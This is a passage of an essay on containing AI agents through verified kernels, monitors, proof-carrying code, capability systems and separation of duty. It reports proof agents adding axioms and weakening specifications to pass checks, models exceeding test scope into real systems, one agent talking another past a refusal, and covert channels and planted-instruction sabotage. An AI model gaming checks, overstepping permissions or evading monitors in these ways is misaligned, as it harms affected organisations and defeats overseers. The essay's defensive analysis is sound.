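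No computer runs all of Linux, since much of the code supports hardware that a given machine lacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025), the code for different processor families came to about 4.5 million lines, of which an ordinary PC needs less than half a million. If a carefully trimmed host used only a twentieth of the C code, that would still be about 960,000 lines, a hundred times as much as seL4. Anderson counted instructions rather than lines, but even at one instruction per line, the trimmed kernel would be nearly ten times the size he had despaired of validating. Linux also keeps growing. Version 6.19 has about 181,000 more lines of C than 6.18, an increase nearly twenty times the size of seL4.

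An agent can reach only some of this code, but the parts within its reach have had flaws. Cloud Hypervisor's *Run Cloud Virtual Machines Securely and Efficiently* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project fixed a vulnerability in how it handles disk images, the host files that serve as a virtual machine's disks. One image format lets an image name a second file to read data from. The fixes suggest that if the hypervisor guesses the format from the disk's first bytes, a program inside the virtual machine might write bytes there that name a private file on the host. The new version doesn't open second files by default, and it lets the operator state the format.

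The proxy is exposed too. It has to interpret whatever the agent sends, and because it decrypts the traffic, it also handles any passwords the traffic contains. OpenAI's package service was exposed in much the same way.

AI makes this exposed code riskier because it helps people find flaws. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent that wrote precise specifications of what pKVM, a hypervisor for Android, should do. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to exploit, unnecessary code becomes 10 to 100 times as large a liability.

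### Moving Linux out of the trusted part

Engineers can put a small isolation component underneath a large hypervisor, so that the hypervisor no longer has to be correct. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has done this with the component announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025). The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it to reach a virtual machine's memory, processor registers or devices (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The engine now runs on every machine AWS rents out with its Graviton5 processor.

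AWS's engineers used a proof assistant to show that the engine matches its specification and that operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private data. They also proved that this data stays hidden except where the design permits its release. That is a form of noninterference, which a monitor alone can't enforce exactly.

The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan announced in December 2025 that they covered "all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues described a narrower scope in 2026. Their roughly 330,000 lines of models and proofs covered the core operations for managing virtual machines and some memory-fault handling, but not yet PCI devices or the simulated interrupt controller. Saidi adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Other projects use the word "verified" with much less evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*,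 says that PunkGo, a monitor for agents, is built on a "verified kernel", but lists machine-checked verification as future work.

An engine like this could protect Baker's mail proxy if the proxy ran in a second virtual machine, because the agent couldn't access the proxy's memory. seL4 could do the same job. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* reports that seL4's developers have extended their proofs to Arm's support for virtual machines. But the proxy would still have to handle the agent's requests correctly, and if it ran on Linux, Baker would still depend on Linux. To remove Linux from the TCB, engineers would have to make the proxy and the file server run without it. This is easier if the agent needs less. For example, an agent that only sends email could use a small program that accepts messages in one fixed format instead of a general web proxy.

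### A correct monitor with a mistaken policy

AWS has also verified the software that evaluates access requests across its services, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years rebuilding it in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and showed that the new version behaves the same way as the old one. But customers write their own policies, and the verified software will enforce a policy even if it contains a mistake.

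Verifying a mechanism means showing that the code applies its rules. People still have to validate the policy by checking whether the rules express what they want, because no proof about the code can establish that.

The difference can be hard to spot. Suppose Baker's policy for Kairos marks the payroll file as sensitive by its location. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that this mark doesn't follow the data if the agent moves it before reading it. An agent could rename the payroll file "old shipments", read it under that name and email it to an address that Baker had typed. The monitor would have followed its rules exactly, and a proof that it follows them would still be valid. Somebody has to notice that the rule depends on the file's location, while Baker cares about its contents.

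Software can help with this if the policy is precise enough to analyse. A program could search for any sequence of permitted steps that would let someone outside the payroll office receive the file, but an administrator would have to think of asking that question.

### When a model writes the policy or judges exceptions

A language model can't meet the Anderson panel's third requirement, but how much this matters depends on what the rest of the system lets the model do.

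A model that drafts a policy for a person to check before use is in much the same position as an untrusted programmer. In Progent, though, a model writes new rules for each task, and in automatic use nobody reads them. Even if the code that applies the rules were tiny and fully verified, a mistake by the model could still let an attack through, as Xu and colleagues found on most of the models they tested. This makes the model part of the TCB for authorisation.

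Kairos gives its decision oracle, which is usually a second model, a more limited role. Let $P$ be the effects that the policy releases by itself and $D$ the effects it defers. Whatever the oracle decides, the set $R$ of effects that actually leave satisfies

$$P \subseteq R \subseteq P \cup D$$

If the oracle refuses everything, only $P$ leaves. If an attacker controls the oracle completely, $D$ leaves too, but nothing that the policy forbids. Confinement holds in both cases, and only authorisation is at risk. Engineers can prove that the oracle can't release anything outside $D$, much as Nibaldi wanted for trusted processes, even though nobody can prove that its decisions are wise.

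This limit is more useful when $D$ is small, and explicit prohibitions keep dangerous effects out of $D$. The policies in the AgentDojo tests contained no prohibitions, because Hempel and colleagues thought that rules based on known attacks would have made the results look too good. During attacks, the policy released 72 per cent of effects without the oracle, and the oracle refused more than half of the rest. An office that wanted a firm limit could forbid payroll data from ever leaving, but it would then have to send legitimate payroll files some other way.

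The oracle also doesn't have to be the strongest model. Hempel and colleagues tried three sizes of Qwen3.5 as agent and as oracle on the banking tasks, and scored the results by multiplying the share of harmless tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. Using the smallest model as the oracle lowered the score by 10.7 to 12.5 points for two of the agents, but didn't lower it for the third.

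### Proof-carrying code

Models can also write parts of the enclosure. Some projects don't allow this. For example, Cloud Hypervisor has rejected code written with language models since version 48, according to Techzine's *Cloud Hypervisor prohibits AI-generated code in new release*. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed dealing with untrusted programmers differently, by accepting a program from anyone as long as it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules.

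Suppose Baker's agent writes a fast filter for the mail proxy. Each message occupies $n$ bytes of memory starting at address $b$, and the filter may read those bytes and nothing else. The method works like this:

1. The office publishes its rule about which addresses the filter may read.
2. The agent sends the program, with notes about facts that hold at certain points, such as the range of a counter.
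3. Ordinary software in the office turns the program and the rule into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
4. The agent supplies a proof of the formula, and a small checker tests every step.
5. If the proof is valid, the office runs the filter without checking its memory accesses again.

The filter might use a counter $i$ that starts at 0 and goes up by one as long as $i < n$, reading the byte at $b+i$ each time. Part of the formula is then

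$$0 \le i < n \;\Rightarrow\; b \le b+i < b+n$$

This is easy to prove. If the agent had made the common mistake of looping while $i \le n$, the last read would be at $b+n$, one byte past the end of the message. The proof would have to show that $b+n < b+n$, which is false, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the filter. The office doesn't need to know whether the agent made a mistake or was trying to read something it shouldn't.

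Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great skill. The TCB therefore contains the rule, the software that produces the formula, the checker and the hardware, but not the program's author. Necula and Peter Lee had used this method for packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel.

With the same method, an untrusted model could write the proxy, the file server or the kernel of its own enclosure. A hidden way past the checks would break the specification, so the model couldn't prove that the code met it. But the model could still hide something in behaviour the specification doesn't cover. For example, if the specification doesn't restrict timing, a proxy with a valid proof could leak a password through the delays between messages.

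The office must also run exactly the program it checked. This is simple if one machine does both. If the program runs on somebody else's computer, *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* recommends attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. The essay warns that attestation offers limited protection against someone with physical possession of the machine.

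### How much cheaper proofs have become

The main obstacle used to be the labor of writing proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years, and seL4 took far longer.

AI has since produced enormous machine-checked proofs in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how the company's agents took 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. Software is harder in another way, because a new kernel needs a new and much longer specification, whereas mathematicians had long agreed on what these theorems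 state.

Results on software have improved quickly too. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show where existing models failed, even after several attempts with the proof assistant's error messages. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent solved over 80 per cent of 849 proof tasks from real systems. In July, Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) described agents that had written and verified security software, including code for TLS 1.3 and certificates. A network proxy needs code of this kind to handle encrypted web traffic.

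The most relevant result for enclosures is the verification of MIT's xv6 kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). xv6 is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of code that runs on several processor cores and has its own file system. The proof covers the 8,725 processor instructions that the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers the start-up code, which seL4's original proof had assumed to be correct. Among other things, it shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that could have made a new program execute instructions left over from an earlier one.

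The two researchers used Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and paid less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of servers. If both worked every day, the proof took about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the proofs cover different things. For example, the xv6 proof doesn't show that one process can't learn another's secrets, which the seL4 group later proved for its own kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had also worked on verified systems for years.

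Updating the proofs also took little work. The researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it 26 times, and each change moved instructions and broke proofs. Among the 25 updates with surviving records, the typical repair took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two requests from a person. Repairs this fast could keep a proof current as new versions come out, whereas Orange Book evaluations often fell behind.

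But the agents couldn't plan the proof by themselves. They were good at completing proofs from clear specifications but poor at finding the right concepts. For the file system, they described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, and their specifications became unmanageable until the researchers made them define files and directories first.

The agents also took shortcuts. One agent stuck on a proof changed the kernel's code and added an axiom (an assumption the checker accepts without proof), which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Others weakened specifications to make them easier to prove. The researchers responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, and their build system reports every axiom the final theorem uses.

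A proof checker can't detect that a valid theorem is useless. The researchers' theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had written this down in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full. They found out only late in the project, when they asked whether all the work was finished.

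### Is the specification the hard part?

A common objection to using formal proofs for AI safety is that the specification is harder to write than the proof. People want to know whether an agent will harm someone, and nobody can write that as a formula. A formula for Baker's office would have to describe the interests of everyone who works there and the physical effects of sending an aircraft to the wrong place. The proof would not cover anything the formula left out.

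The usual reply is that an enclosure needs a specification only of its interface, which is a good answer for confinement. We can prove that "no packet leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it" without defining harm, because the statement is only about packets. The reply doesn't help with authorisation, because whether Bob should receive the fuel budget depends on how the office works.

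Even an interface takes a lot of work to specify. To understand the final theorem about xv6, a reader needs 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions, nearly as many lines as the kernel has. About 1,600 of them describe the behaviour that the theorem permits, and the other 3,000 or so mostly describe memory and devices. The theorem also relies on the official model of the RISC-V processor, which is another 21,000 lines, and the researchers found a bug in that too.

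They ran 77 tests comparing their description of the hardware with a real circuit board and two simulated machines, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model of the disk always handled requests in order, but the simulated disk sometimes didn't, so the theorem didn't apply to that disk until they corrected the model and repaired the proofs. Engineers can find mistakes like this by running more tests, and they can reuse the corrected model for the next kernel, but there is no comparable way to test a formula that defines harm to an office.

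The xv6 proof also includes a sandbox for running unknown programs, which blocks actions such as opening or deleting files. The theorem implies that a sandboxed program can't change any file unless another program has already given it access. But the program can still write to the screen, where it could display a fake command prompt and wait for somebody to type into it. So once a user has run a sandboxed program, the theorem places no limit on what the screen may show until the machine restarts.

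## How far must the model still be trusted when the monitor works?

A working monitor keeps a model within its permissions, but people still have to trust the model to use those permissions well. How much they have to trust it depends on the job. An agent that can make 20 transfers a day of up to $1,000 each can lose at most $20,000 a day. If an agent writes code for other people to run, that code can do harm that no limit on the agent's own actions would contain.

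Neither agent is "trusted" in the technical sense, because the monitor enforces the policy whatever the agent does. The harm comes from actions that the policy allows. Employers have the same problem with their staff, and the Air Force and commercial firms dealt with it in different ways.

### What clearance did for the Air Force

The Anderson panel's monitor limited each program to what its user had permission to access. It could keep an officer with a secret clearance out of a top-secret file, but it couldn't stop him from reading a secret file and repeating its contents to a foreign government. To prevent that kind of misuse, the Air Force relied on investigators who checked a person's background before he received access to secrets, and checked more thoroughly for higher clearances.

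Clearance was a decision to trust somebody, and that decision could be wrong. Anderson wrote that giving everyone on a machine the highest clearance eliminated the threat from inside "by definition", since under the rules all users were equally reliable. But he thought some known espionage cases gave at least as much reason to worry about cleared people who later became untrustworthy. He cited Martin and Mitchell, two NSA cryptologists who defected to the Soviet Union in 1960.

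Trust in people also made technical failures less serious. Anderson noted that security staff didn't generally treat an accidental disclosure as a disaster, because the person who saw the wrong document probably meant no harm.

An agent working for Baker has Baker's permissions, but the investigation that cleared Baker revealed nothing about the model.

### What could take the place of clearance?

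The nearest equivalent for a model is evidence about its behaviour, which a developer collects before giving the model access to anything important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment affects its models' behaviour generally without the company knowing. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and tests of the models themselves.

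In some ways, a developer can investigate a model far more thoroughly than anyone can investigate a person. It can put the model in the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. To look for more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

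But such records are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Candidates for security clearance may also behave well while investigators are watching, but unlike models, they haven't practised on the investigators' questions thousands of times.

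A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the computers around it. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. A clearance would therefore have to name the harness as well as the model, and somebody would have to renew it when either changed. It would also have to remain valid whatever the model read, since a planted instruction can redirect a model mid-task. And a mistake in clearing a model affects every copy of it, whereas a mistake in clearing an officer lets in one person.

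### The confused deputy

Even a program that nobody has corrupted can misuse its authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted it to record which language features customers used, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory.
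2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information.
3. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system agreed, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

The operating system had applied its rules correctly. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did.

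The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy considers some obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information anywhere in SYSX, but somebody authorized to use that directory might have a good reason to ask for it. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to that file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody might have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy needed 14 "ands" and "ors" to write them down.

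Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the customer. The compiler had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply. Tymshare added a call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that seL4 also uses. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

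This solves only part of the problem for an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which parts of the code worked for Tymshare and which worked for the customer, and lacked only a way to express it. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's text in the same form, so if it holds several capabilities, it may use the wrong one. Capabilities work better when ordinary software hands them out. If Baker picks the shipments file from a list and the harness gives the agent a capability for that file alone, a planted instruction can't make the agent open the payroll file. But if he gives the agent his whole mailbox, a planted instruction can still direct it to any message there.

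What a model is permitted to do can also differ from what was intended when nobody is tricking it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

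A monitor that enforced "internet access allowed" would not have stopped the model from contacting them. A policy that allowed only the simulated network's addresses could have, but the testers would have had to write it beforehand. The Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

### Clark and Wilson's rules for business

Businesses have long had to give valuable permissions to people they can't fully trust. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military security with the way companies protect their accounts. A company mostly wants to prevent fraud and mistakes, so how people can change an account matters more than who can read it. That October, government and professional bodies held a workshop in response, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

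Clark and Wilson turned three habits of good bookkeeping into rules for computers:

1. A clerk can't edit the ledger directly. He can only run approved transactions, such as "pay invoice", which reduces the cash balance and makes a matching entry elsewhere so that the books still balance.
2. Different people order goods, confirm that they arrived and approve the payment. This is separation of duty, and it means that a clerk who wants to pay a false invoice needs an accomplice.
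3. Somebody certifies that each procedure works properly, and that the list of who may run which procedure keeps the duties apart. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

The computer enforces the list, and people do the certifying. An entry in the Anderson panel's table might allow Baker to write to the ledger, while an entry in Clark and Wilson's list would allow him to run "pay invoice" on the suppliers' accounts. Anderson had come across systems that limited users to a fixed set of programs. He thought this reduced the threat from a malicious user but didn't remove it, because such a user could still look for flaws by entering false or nonsensical data.

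Clark and Wilson also require somebody to certify that any procedure accepting unchecked data, such as a typed invoice, will always either turn it into valid data or reject it. Nobody can certify that a language model will handle every invoice correctly, so a model can replace the clerk, who chooses which approved procedure to run, but not a procedure itself.

The scheme depends on the procedures staying correct, which is hard when a company often changes its software. Firms also found other ways to get the same result. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product that protects financial transactions and separates duties sensibly, but meets neither the Orange Book's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

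They also give an example of a dynamic separation of duty rule that the Orange Book's mechanisms can't enforce by themselves. Under such a rule, two clerks might each be allowed to enter and approve payments, but neither could approve a payment he had entered. A monitor can enforce this if it records who entered each payment.

Separation of duty works best when the people make different mistakes. Suppose each of two approvers misses one bad payment in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one in 10,000. If they miss the same payments, they both miss one in 100, and the second approver adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are probably closer to the second case.

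Agents can also persuade each other to drop a refusal. During the July incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents rejected improper proposals, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. So agents sometimes check one another, but not reliably.

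### A payment agent with a limit

Suppose Baker's office lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent can only request transfers, and a monitor outside the model refuses any transfer above $1,000 and any request after the twentieth in a day.

Let $m$ be the largest transfer, $n$ the number of transfers allowed each day, and $d$ the number of days before somebody notices a problem and stops the agent. Whatever the agent does, the loss $L$ satisfies

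$$L \le d \times n \times m$$

The office can lose at most $20,000 if somebody checks the account every day, or $140,000 if somebody checks once a week. It can calculate these limits without knowing whether the agent is competent, hostile or under a stranger's influence, and then only has to decide whether it can afford the loss.

The figure is correct only if the rule is precise. Each gap in the table would let the agent lose more.

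| Gap in the rule | What the agent could do | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| The count restarts at midnight | Send 20 transfers just before midnight and 20 just after, losing $40,000 within minutes | Count transfers over any 24 hours |
| Each agent has its own limit | Start four sub-agents, which together with the first could lose $100,000 a day | Count all transfers from the account |
| The limit doesn't specify a currency | Send 1,000 pounds instead of 1,000 dollars | Convert the amount to dollars first |
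| One request can set up a repeating payment | Create 20 new daily payments each day | Count every payment when the money moves |

The limit also covers only money that leaves the account. If the agent fails to pay an insurance premium, the office could lose far more than $20,000. As Schneider's results imply, a monitor that can only refuse requests can't make the agent pay the premium.

The model can also encode information in the transfer amounts. Each amount can be any of 100,000 values from one cent to $1,000, so 20 transfers can carry about 332 bits. That is enough to send an accomplice a 256-bit encryption key in a day without exceeding the limit.

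Clark and Wilson's rules would reduce the risk further. If "pay invoice" accepts only invoices that match an order and a delivery record, and people rather than the agent enter both records, the agent can't pay an invented supplier by itself. It could still pay a real invoice twice unless the procedure checks for duplicates.

### A coding agent without one

Suppose a second agent maintains the office's software, including the program that enforces the transfer limit. The agent has permission to change the code, test it and commit it to the shared version that the office installs.

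The agent changes the counter so that it returns to zero whenever the program restarts. It may have made a mistake, followed an instruction that somebody planted in a bug report, or committed sabotage. Every step is within the agent's permissions. Once the office installs the new version, anyone who can make transfers and restart the program can keep sending batches of 20 until the account is empty.

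Limiting the number of commits wouldn't help, because one line of code is enough to do harm. The harm comes later, and its size depends on how many machines run the code, for how long and with what permissions. The monitor can't measure any of this when it checks the commit. With one permitted action, an agent could plant a flaw that costs a dollar a day on each of 10,000 machines, which adds up to $3.65 million in a year.

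The office could restore the $20,000 limit by keeping the transfer monitor's code out of the agent's reach and making every payment program go through that monitor. The limit would then hold even if the agent wrote faulty payment code. For other properties that it can specify exactly, the office could require a proof, as in Necula's method. But if a flight-planning program sent an aircraft to the wrong airfield, neither control would catch the mistake unless somebody had written a rule or specification that excluded it.

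The remaining safeguard is review by somebody else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists reviews of proposed code changes among its "blocking interventions", alongside sandboxing. Review is a form of separation of duty, because the agent can't deploy its change alone. A monitor can check whether somebody approved the change, but not whether the reviewer understood it. The Anderson panel addressed this problem by having people with security clearances write the security code, so the office again needs some equivalent of clearance for the agent.

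### Should safety come from the monitor or the model?

The opinion piece in The Next Web argues that enforcement belongs outside the model because a model meets none of the Anderson panel's three requirements, for much the same reasons that rules in a prompt fail them. It adds that even a perfectly aligned model couldn't give an auditor a record of who used it, on what data and under whose policy. It accepts that alignment is necessary, but for other purposes.

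This argument is convincing for the payment agent. A simple counter lets the office state a maximum loss of $20,000, and no amount of training would do that. The argument is weaker for the coding agent. The office could use a log to find which agent committed the faulty line and then examine that agent's other changes, but the log wouldn't limit the damage.

External controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, a misconfiguration connected models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. Once that control had failed, the effect on other organisations' systems depended on what the models did.

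People disagree about how much such incidents reveal about a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. The misconfiguration and the models' behaviour both contributed, since a model that stopped at the first sign of a real company's system would have done less harm. But the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, which makes the models' intentions harder to judge.

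OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it needs alignment, control and security together. Its tested sandbox had failed, and the company had left several of its usual safeguards off. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI is therefore combining stronger infrastructure and more monitoring with changes to training. The new training rewards models that recognise an impossible task and stop or ask for clarification. It also teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions even if they find exposed passwords.

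The hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured suggests how much a model's usual behaviour can matter. If a model compromised its surroundings in one run out of 100, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to about one in 10,000. However, OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the measurement doesn't separate their effects, and it doesn't test the new training.

For the payment agent, better training would not change the $20,000 maximum, but it should reduce the office's actual losses and would make unpaid bills less likely. For the coding agent, it would help against flaws that reviewers miss. OpenAI's position therefore fits both examples better than relying on external enforcement alone. But training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour, as it did when the model mainly responsible for the July incident increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its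 tools while OpenAI was training it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

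*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It also says Anthropic has raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

A model's capability matters little for the payment agent, because a weak model can already send 20 bad transfers and even a brilliant one can't get more than that past a correct monitor. The limit should therefore hold for future models too. Capability matters much more for the coding agent, because a weak model that tried to plant a flaw might choose an obvious one, while a stronger model could write one that looks like an honest mistake.

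This protection will weaken as models improve, and evaluators may not know when it is gone. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

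Similarly, if the code reviewer in Baker's office finds fewer faults after the office switches to a stronger model, the code may have improved, or the remaining faults may have become too subtle for him to notice.
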